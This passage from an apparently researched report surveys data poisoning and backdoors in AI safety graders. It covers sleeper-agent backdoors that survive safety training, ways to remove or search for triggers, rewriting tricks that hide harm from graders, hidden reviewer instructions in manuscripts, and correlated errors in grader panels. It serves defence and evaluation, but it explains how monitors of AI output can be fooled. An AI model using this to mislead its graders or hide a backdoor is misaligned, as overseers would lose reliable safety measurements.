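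The study by Clarke and colleagues does not show that clean fine-tuning after an attack is dangerous, because it mixed clean and poisoned data in one run. The repair in *BadJudge* came after the poisoned training ended. The language models that Clarke and colleagues tested had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the German backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean data.

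### Backdoors that outlast safety training

Much of the worry about removing poison comes from a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained "sleeper agents", models with backdoors for harmful behaviour such as writing malicious code. According to a survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), these backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests but still had the backdoor. The researchers had deliberately trained these backdoors into assistants rather than graders.

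Later research is more encouraging, mostly for defenders who already know something about the backdoor. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, describe a 2024 follow-up in which simple classifiers could detect sleeper agents from a model's internal activity. They also cite a 2025 study which found that such detection depends heavily on how much poison the attacker used. Souly and colleagues, who knew which behaviour to correct, largely trained away their language-switching backdoor.

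*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents a method that removes backdoors by editing a model's weights, without retraining. Across two model families and six attacks, backdoors succeeded less often after this edit than after any other method tested. The method is meant for defenders who have information about the trigger. The study also found that the internal signal for a backdoor overlaps with the one for refusing harmful requests, so removing the backdoor crudely can make a model less safe.

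A grader's owner usually won't know the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that removing one known backdoor from a model can also suppress others, so the owner might be able to suppress an unknown backdoor by planting a harmless one and then removing it. However, the paper acknowledges that attackers could design backdoors unlike the ones defenders usually practise on. Both studies concern language models in general, and a backdoor that changes a one-word verdict may respond differently.

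### Rewriting the training records

Developers can also try to destroy the trigger before training. Halloran and Bhatt had a language model rewrite every example in a fine-tuning set, guided by similar harmless examples in its prompt. They tested this on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, against five kinds of backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests.

| Defence | Average backdoor success rate | Total running time in one test |
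|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% | 6.4 minutes |
| Changed training method (CROW) | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| Filtering the model's output as it writes (CleanGen) | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

Rewriting every example worked best on average and added 38.5% to the running time, but triggers still succeeded almost a third of the time. The method has no detection or false-alarm rate because it doesn't identify which examples are poisoned. The comparable risk is damage to clean data, but rewriting an ordinary instruction dataset caused no average loss across seven standard benchmarks.

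Halloran and Bhatt also tested poison without a trigger, using 5,000 examples of which 2% were malicious. Before poisoning, the four models complied with an average of 13% of harmful requests. Poisoning raised this average to 69% without rewriting and to 31% with it.

The study did not examine a drawback of this form of rewriting for guard models, which have to learn from harmful text labelled "harmful". If the rewriter makes that text harmless and the label stays, the example becomes mislabelled. A faithful paraphrase would avoid this, but it would leave the attacker's false labels in place. A harmful example marked "safe" would lose its trigger and become an ordinary labelling error. A few such errors should do less damage than a backdoor.

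An evaluator could also paraphrase each response before grading to remove any trigger in it. Tong and colleagues reject this because graders are supposed to judge style as well as content. Style matters less in a safety verdict, but a paraphrase that softened harmful details would lower the measured harm rate even though the responses themselves were no less harmful.

*High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering data for quality removed many openly harmful examples, but that some of the high-quality examples it kept still weakened models' safety. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (draganover, Dur and colleagues) reports an attack that got past even dataset-level defences it describes as unrealistically strong.

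### Searching a finished grader for triggers

Tong's team tried three ways of spotting triggered responses while a poisoned grader was in use. A detector that looks for words that make a sentence less predictable flagged 93.8% of the responses containing the rare word, but also 82.5% of clean ones. Another, which looks for words that abruptly change the model's internal state, flagged none of the rare-word responses and 20% of clean ones. It did somewhat better when the trigger was a sentence structure, flagging 52.5% of those responses. In the last test, a larger model checked whether the grader's written feedback matched its score. It flagged 77.5% of clean responses but only 26.3% of the rare-word ones.

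An owner can instead examine the grader before using it. To test such screening, Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen* (2026). They assumed the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. In one group of models, the backdoor made a safety classifier label harmful prompts "safe". The table shows the strongest such backdoor for each base model.

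| Base model | Harmful prompts missed without the trigger | Harmful prompts missed with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1% | 100% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 14% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 96% |

These measurements were made directly on graders, although the graders labelled prompts, not responses. They also suggest that an attacker needs few false labels. Most of the models were trained on data that was 10% poison, or roughly 70 to 170 false labels at the paper's dataset sizes, far fewer than the 1,000 in the smallest attack in *BadJudge*. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied the classifiers that Anthropic trains to block harmful requests and outputs. They found that a small, constant number of poisoned examples planted a backdoor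 whatever the size of the training set. The pattern that Souly's team found in assistants therefore holds for at least one kind of safety classifier. Planting the backdoor also tended to make the classifier less robust, which might reveal the attack in ordinary tests.

The simplest search in *ToxScreen* was the most successful. The team inserted the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 test prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. Across all four kinds of backdoor, the planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one and instead produced general-purpose jailbreaks.

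A real defender would do worse, because nobody would put the trigger on the list or reveal where in the prompt it belongs. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include any given token less than a fifth of the time. Searching the whole vocabulary is possible, but it would require 19 million short verdicts, compared with about 3.6 million for the team's list. Hughes and colleagues used a single processor for models of up to about 13 billion parameters but don't give running times. At an assumed 100 verdicts a second, searching the list would take ten hours and searching the full vocabulary a little over two days. There are 16 billion possible two-token phrases, which is too many to test.

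The search also produces false alarms. The trigger ranked first in the Qwen3 4B safety classifier, but 97% of the random tokens also changed the verdict to "safe", so its rank was uninformative. In the OLMo classifier, 22 other tokens ranked above the trigger. The team found that a measure of how an input affects the model's internal workings could separate most of these false candidates from real triggers, but they describe it for refusal and sentiment backdoors, not for safety labels. They also don't report how often the search would flag a clean model as poisoned.

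An owner can reject a grader without identifying the trigger, though. If almost any stray word turns "unsafe" into "safe", the grader is unfit for use whether or not somebody poisoned it. Adding a few hundred random words to harmful test items would have exposed this flaw in the Qwen3 classifier with very little effort.

Backdoors triggered by a topic may also be detectable. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to react to various names for a single politician, and it reacted to the names of other politicians up to 97% of the time. An evaluator could therefore test a short list of likely triggers, such as company names and the usual phrases of each candidate model, without guessing the exact wording. This search would probably still miss a backdoor triggered by a writing style.

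### What human checks can catch

People who label a random sample of responses can expose a backdoor without knowing that it exists, as long as the sample includes triggered items. If the trigger appears in a share q of all items, a random sample of n items misses it with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is 37%. Reducing it to 5% would take about 3,000 items.

These figures overstate how well the check works, because a triggered item is informative only if it is harmful and the grader marks it safe. Suppose 3% of responses are harmful and the trigger is equally common in harmful and harmless ones. Then only 0.003% of all items are both triggered and harmful. A sample of 1,000 would have a 97% chance of containing none of them, and an auditor would have to label about 100,000 items for a 95% chance of seeing one.

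The check is far more effective when one candidate model always emits the trigger, as the attacker's model did in *BadJudge*, because every output sampled from that model then contains the trigger. If 3% of the model's outputs are harmful, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful response and includes three on average. A single miss would prove little, since sound graders also make mistakes, but a grader that normally misses 10% of harmful responses would miss three out of three only once in 1,000 times. The auditor can find more harmful responses with the same amount of work by sampling answers to the most dangerous requests.

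This is another reason to label a separate sample for each candidate model. If an evaluator drew 100 outputs at random from a pool of 20 models, the attacker's model would contribute about five of them, and most samples drawn this way would contain none of its harmful responses.

The same formula applies to checks of training data. If 1% of a grader's fine-tuning records are false, a random sample of 300 misses them all 5% of the time. But 100 false labels among Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million records would be 0.008% of the total, and a sample of 1,000 would miss them all 92% of the time. Since an attacker needs about as many false labels for a large dataset as for a small one, random checks become less useful as datasets grow. Sampling each contributor's work separately would help here too. If one annotator falsified a tenth of their labels, a sample of 30 of their records would include at least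 one false label 96% of the time, regardless of the dataset's size.

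## How does poisoning compare with the errors graders already make?

Unpoisoned graders already make errors as large as some that poisoning has caused. For example, rewriting responses as stories raised one safety grader's missed-harm rate by 24 percentage points. A developer who controls a candidate model's output can influence a grader directly, so poisoning is mainly useful to an attacker who lacks that control.

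### Stories that hide harm

Eiras and colleagues tested four open safety graders on 100 responses, half of them labelled harmful by a majority of three human annotators. They had another model rewrite each response as a bulleted list, a news report or a story while keeping its meaning. When humans labelled the rewritten responses, their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting barely changed how harmful the responses were. The story format still had a large effect on some graders, while the list format had little effect.

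| Grader | Missed-harm rate, original | Missed-harm rate, story | False-alarm rate, original | False-alarm rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The HarmBench classifier, which comes from a widely used red-teaming benchmark, missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories. WildGuard's rise is less certain because it comes from only five responses.

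False alarms can hide these misses in a published harm rate. If 20% of responses were truly harmful, the HarmBench classifier's error rates would give a measured rate of 35.2% for the original responses and 24.0% for the stories. The rate for the stories is closer to the true rate, even though the grader misses three times as much harm in them, because its misses and false alarms largely cancel out.

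WildGuard was the most accurate of the four graders on the original responses, but it missed every harmful item when Eiras's team altered the responses to mislead the graders.

The 24-point rise is larger than the 19 points that harmless Wikipedia passages added to Llama Guard 4's missed-harm rate on queries, but smaller than the 38 points that poisoning added in the guard model from *BadJudge*. The comparisons are rough because the graders and test items differed. The strongest backdoors had much larger effects than style, making some graders miss every triggered prompt, but the researchers who planted them controlled the labels.

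### Near-chance accuracy on jailbroken models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how graders perform when researchers try to make a model comply with harmful requests. The team used five methods, from asking directly to automated jailbreak searches, on four open models. They collected 6,642 human labels for responses to 100 requests from HarmBench.

A grader's original validation may not cover the attack, candidate model or type of harm in such tests. A new attack can distort the wording of responses, a new model has its own way of writing, and some types of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others. All three affected accuracy, and the effects interacted. On responses to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The same classifier had been 83% accurate on the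 original responses in the study by Eiras and colleagues.

These tests used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. The four graders' average accuracy was only slightly higher, though the paper gives it as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Changing the threshold for a "harmful" verdict would not have helped much. JailJudge, one of the four, scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on a measure of how well it separated harmful from harmless responses across all thresholds, where 0.5 is chance.

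However, the set was unusually hard. To save labour, the team had people label only responses that another grader, StrongREJECT, had marked harmful, which excluded most of the refusals that almost any grader labels correctly. People rated 1,437 of these responses (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless. The paper swaps the two percentages, but by its counts most of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were false alarms. The near-chance accuracy therefore doesn't apply to all the responses a grader sees in an ordinary evaluation. The study also can't measure how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it marked safe.

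The errors still matter for published robustness results. Researchers usually count an attack on a request as successful if the grader flags any attempt. An attack that makes many attempts therefore has many chances to cause a false alarm. If a grader wrongly flags each harmless response with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in N attempts is

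1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

For example, if f were 1%, 100 attempts would produce at least one false success 63% of the time. One method in the study, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In the case the paper highlights, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the team multiplied each rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also rated harmful.

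These false alarms make candidate models look less safe than they are, while an attacker who wants a lenient grader needs the opposite error. But either error can reverse a ranking of models. A defence may also appear to work because it changes how a model writes, without making the model any safer.

### The same grader with a different prompt

The wording of the grading prompt also affects how easily a grader can be misled. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RobustJudge, a system for testing graders on responses altered to win a better verdict. In one test, graders chose between a good translation and a deliberately poor one. The table shows how often they failed to choose the good one under the same attack with each of three widely used prompts.

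| Grading prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 37.5% | 6.7% |
| Arena-Hard | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Google Vertex | 49.2% | 73.3% |

The Arena-Hard prompt was the worst of the three for Mistral and the best for Llama, so evaluators need to test a prompt on the grader they plan to use before they can call it robust. The team also searched for a better prompt and found one that reduced Mistral's failure rate to 14.2%. They tuned it on a third model, OpenChat, but across three attacks OpenChat failed more often with the new prompt (6.1%) than with Arena-Hard (2.1%).

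Newer or more capable models were not consistently harder to mislead. Across seven attacks on single-response scoring, the altered response received an undeservedly higher score in 62% of cases from JudgeLM-13B, an older model trained for grading, and in 83% from GPT-5. These percentages include any increase, however small, and GPT-5's scores rose by only 1.2 points out of 10 on average after allowing for changes in quality. Scores from gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model, rose in 92% of cases and by 2.6 points on average.

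None of these tasks was safety grading, so the exact rates may not carry over. But the results suggest that a backdoor might work better or worse when an evaluator uses different instructions, and most of the poisoning experiments tested a grader with a single prompt.

### What can poisoning add?

An attacker can either change the graded response or plant text elsewhere. The table's entries for delay and traces are inferred from how each route works, and its costs come from experiments that are not directly comparable.

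| Route | Access needed | Cost | Delay before effect | Reach | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded response | Candidate model, its input or its output | Low for a fixed change, higher for an automated search | None | Altered responses, under any grader the change misleads | Stored responses |
| Pretraining data | Public web pages | Thousands of posted comments or more, by rough estimate | Until a developer trains a new base model and builds a grader on it | Every grader built on that model, if the effect survives | Public pages and crawl archives |
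| Fine-tuning data | Training records and, for strong effects, their labels | As few as 70 to 170 false labels in one study | Until the next training run | Everyone who uses that grader | Stored records, and contributors' names if the developer kept them |
| Retrieved text | Documents the grader reads | About eight items per claim in a fact-checking test | Until the search system indexes them | Graders that retrieve them | Documents, if the evaluator saves them |

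The first route is quick, and experiments on safety graders directly support it. The developer of the candidate model, who has an interest in a low harm rate, can also use it. Poisoning would have to offer this developer something more to be worth the delay. Its possible advantages are that it lasts across evaluations, affects everyone who uses the grader, and leaves the graded text looking ordinary.

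A backdoor in a grader's weights lasts across evaluations for as long as people use that version of the grader. But a developer could also train a candidate model to write in a way that misleads graders, and that effect would last as long as people used the candidate. The backdoor can also fade if the grader is later trained on clean data, and a developer who replaces the grader may remove the backdoor without knowing it was there.

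Poisoning's advantage of affecting every user is clearest for a poisoned guard model that many companies download. It is less certain for a poisoned base model, because no experiment has followed one piece of planted web text into several graders. Misleading responses can also work on more than one grader. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which short phrases found using a small open model also raised the scores given by larger models, including GPT-3.5. They also review a 2025 study in which attacks transferred between open models 50% to 63% of the time.

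Some poisoning triggers, such as a writing style or a company name, would look like ordinary text, but the style trigger in *BadJudge* worked only when the attacker controlled the labels. Changing the style of a response, for example by writing it as a story, can also mislead some graders without any poisoning, and the result still looks ordinary. Poisoning lets the attacker choose which feature changes the verdict instead of relying on a weakness the grader already has.

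Attackers have less need for this kind of concealment because detection tools often miss altered responses. In tests by Li and colleagues, the best-balanced defence was a second language model that screened each response. Attacks still succeeded 27% of the time, and the screen rejected a third of harmless responses. However, an evaluator who keeps the altered responses can examine them later or regrade them with another model. With a backdoor, the stored response might contain nothing suspicious, and the evidence would be in training data that the evaluator may never see.

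Poisoning is therefore most useful to someone outside the candidate's developer, such as a competitor who wants another company's model to look harmful or a group that wants a certain kind of content to pass. Such an attack seems possible through false labels, but no one has tested it with planted web pages.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

In 2025, journalists reported that some research manuscripts contained hidden instructions telling automated reviewers to give favourable assessments. The people who added these instructions evidently thought an automated grader was worth manipulating. But this was not poisoning, because the instructions were in the manuscripts being graded rather than in training data or retrieved text.

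Li and colleagues tested a commercial grading service run by Alibaba. In a single example, adding irrelevant text to a flawed response greatly changed its score, even though the flaws remained. The service graded general quality rather than safety.

The poisoning research described so far includes no real case in which planted training data or retrieved text changed a safety grade. The nine attack studies that Al Masoud and colleagues catalogue are all researchers' experiments. Text from anti-crawler tools did reach a public training corpus, but nobody has tested whether it affected a grader. The absence of reported cases is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because academic reviews would not include an incident that a company kept private, and backdoors are designed to avoid notice.

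### Nine graders, about two independent votes

Evaluators often use several graders in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes. This works best if the graders err independently. Researchers estimate how much independent evidence a panel provides with

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of graders and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, each grader counts in full. If ρ is 1, the whole panel is worth one vote.

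*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them. The panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member. People also disagreed about many of these questions, so some of the "errors" are disputed cases. But on questions where at least 80% of 100 annotators agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

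Safety judgements show a similar pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested panels on 300 response pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences.

| Panel | Number of graders | Average accuracy of members | Independent votes | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, pairwise prompt | 5 | 65% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 71% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
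| Six frontier models and the five open ones | 11 | 67% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The three leading models came from different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.60, and their majority vote was less accurate than the average member. The mixed panel did best, but it judged only ten more of the 300 pairs correctly than the three leading models did. On general preference questions, the three leading models were more accurate than the mixed panel, at 93.3% against 91.5%. Mixing strong and weak models therefore adds independent evidence but does not always give better verdicts.

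Shared errors can also make a difference between two models look more certain than it is. In one set of tests, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 response pairs and compared two ways of checking whether the preferred responses won significantly more often. In 28% of the samples, the result was significant only if they counted each grader's vote as separate evidence.

Choosing graders from different companies may protect against poisoning better than it protects against ordinary errors. In both studies, models from different families shared almost as many errors as related models did, but a backdoor would affect only the graders whose training included the poison. Suppose three graders each independently miss 10% of harmful responses, and the majority decides. The panel misses 2.8%. If a backdoor makes one grader always answer "safe" when a response contains the trigger, the panel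 misses 19% of the harmful responses that contain it. If two graders share the backdoor, the panel misses all of those responses. An evaluator should therefore check which base models the graders come from, as well as which companies released them.

Measuring the correlation between votes might not reveal a group of graders that fail together. Hossain's team simulated such a group by reversing the correct answers on selected pairs. As they reversed more answers, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel appeared more independent even as its majority verdicts became less reliable.

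No study discussed here has tested a panel that contains a poisoned grader. The closest evidence comes from attacks that put misleading text in the graded item. Al Masoud and colleagues report that these attacks succeeded 10% to 19% of the time against a committee of seven different models, compared with 50% to 68% against single open models and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

On jailbroken outputs, agreement among graders was a poor sign that they were right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that for some types of request the graders were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. The accuracy of three of the four graders fell from 51–59% to 17–30% on responses that every other grader had misjudged.

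### Which responses should people check?

Human labels provide outside evidence that a panel of graders lacks, but they help more with measuring the panel's errors than with correcting its vote. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to choose a voting rule for each dataset. This method gained 0.12 percentage points on new preference data, too little to distinguish from zero, and it chose a simple majority on all eight factual datasets. Kohli found that weighting graders by their accuracy on human-labelled questions also made almost no difference.

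Another option is to test only on requests that graders handle well. *Coin Flip* selected 41 such types of request, which raised average accuracy to 70%. This makes results more reliable but removes the subtle harms that are hardest to judge. An attacker could exploit a grader's weakness on those harms without affecting the test results.

Detecting poison depends most on which responses people label. That team corrected attack success rates using labels for responses that a grader had flagged. This is a sensible way to find false alarms, but it would hardly reveal a backdoor that makes a grader mark harmful responses safe. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 responses, 200 of them harmful, poisoning raised the missed-harm rate from 10% to 50%. The share of flagged responses that were truly harmful would fall only from 92% to 86%, while the harmful share of responses marked safe would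 rise from 2.5% to 11.3%. People who checked 100 randomly chosen responses marked safe would find about 11 harmful ones instead of two or three.
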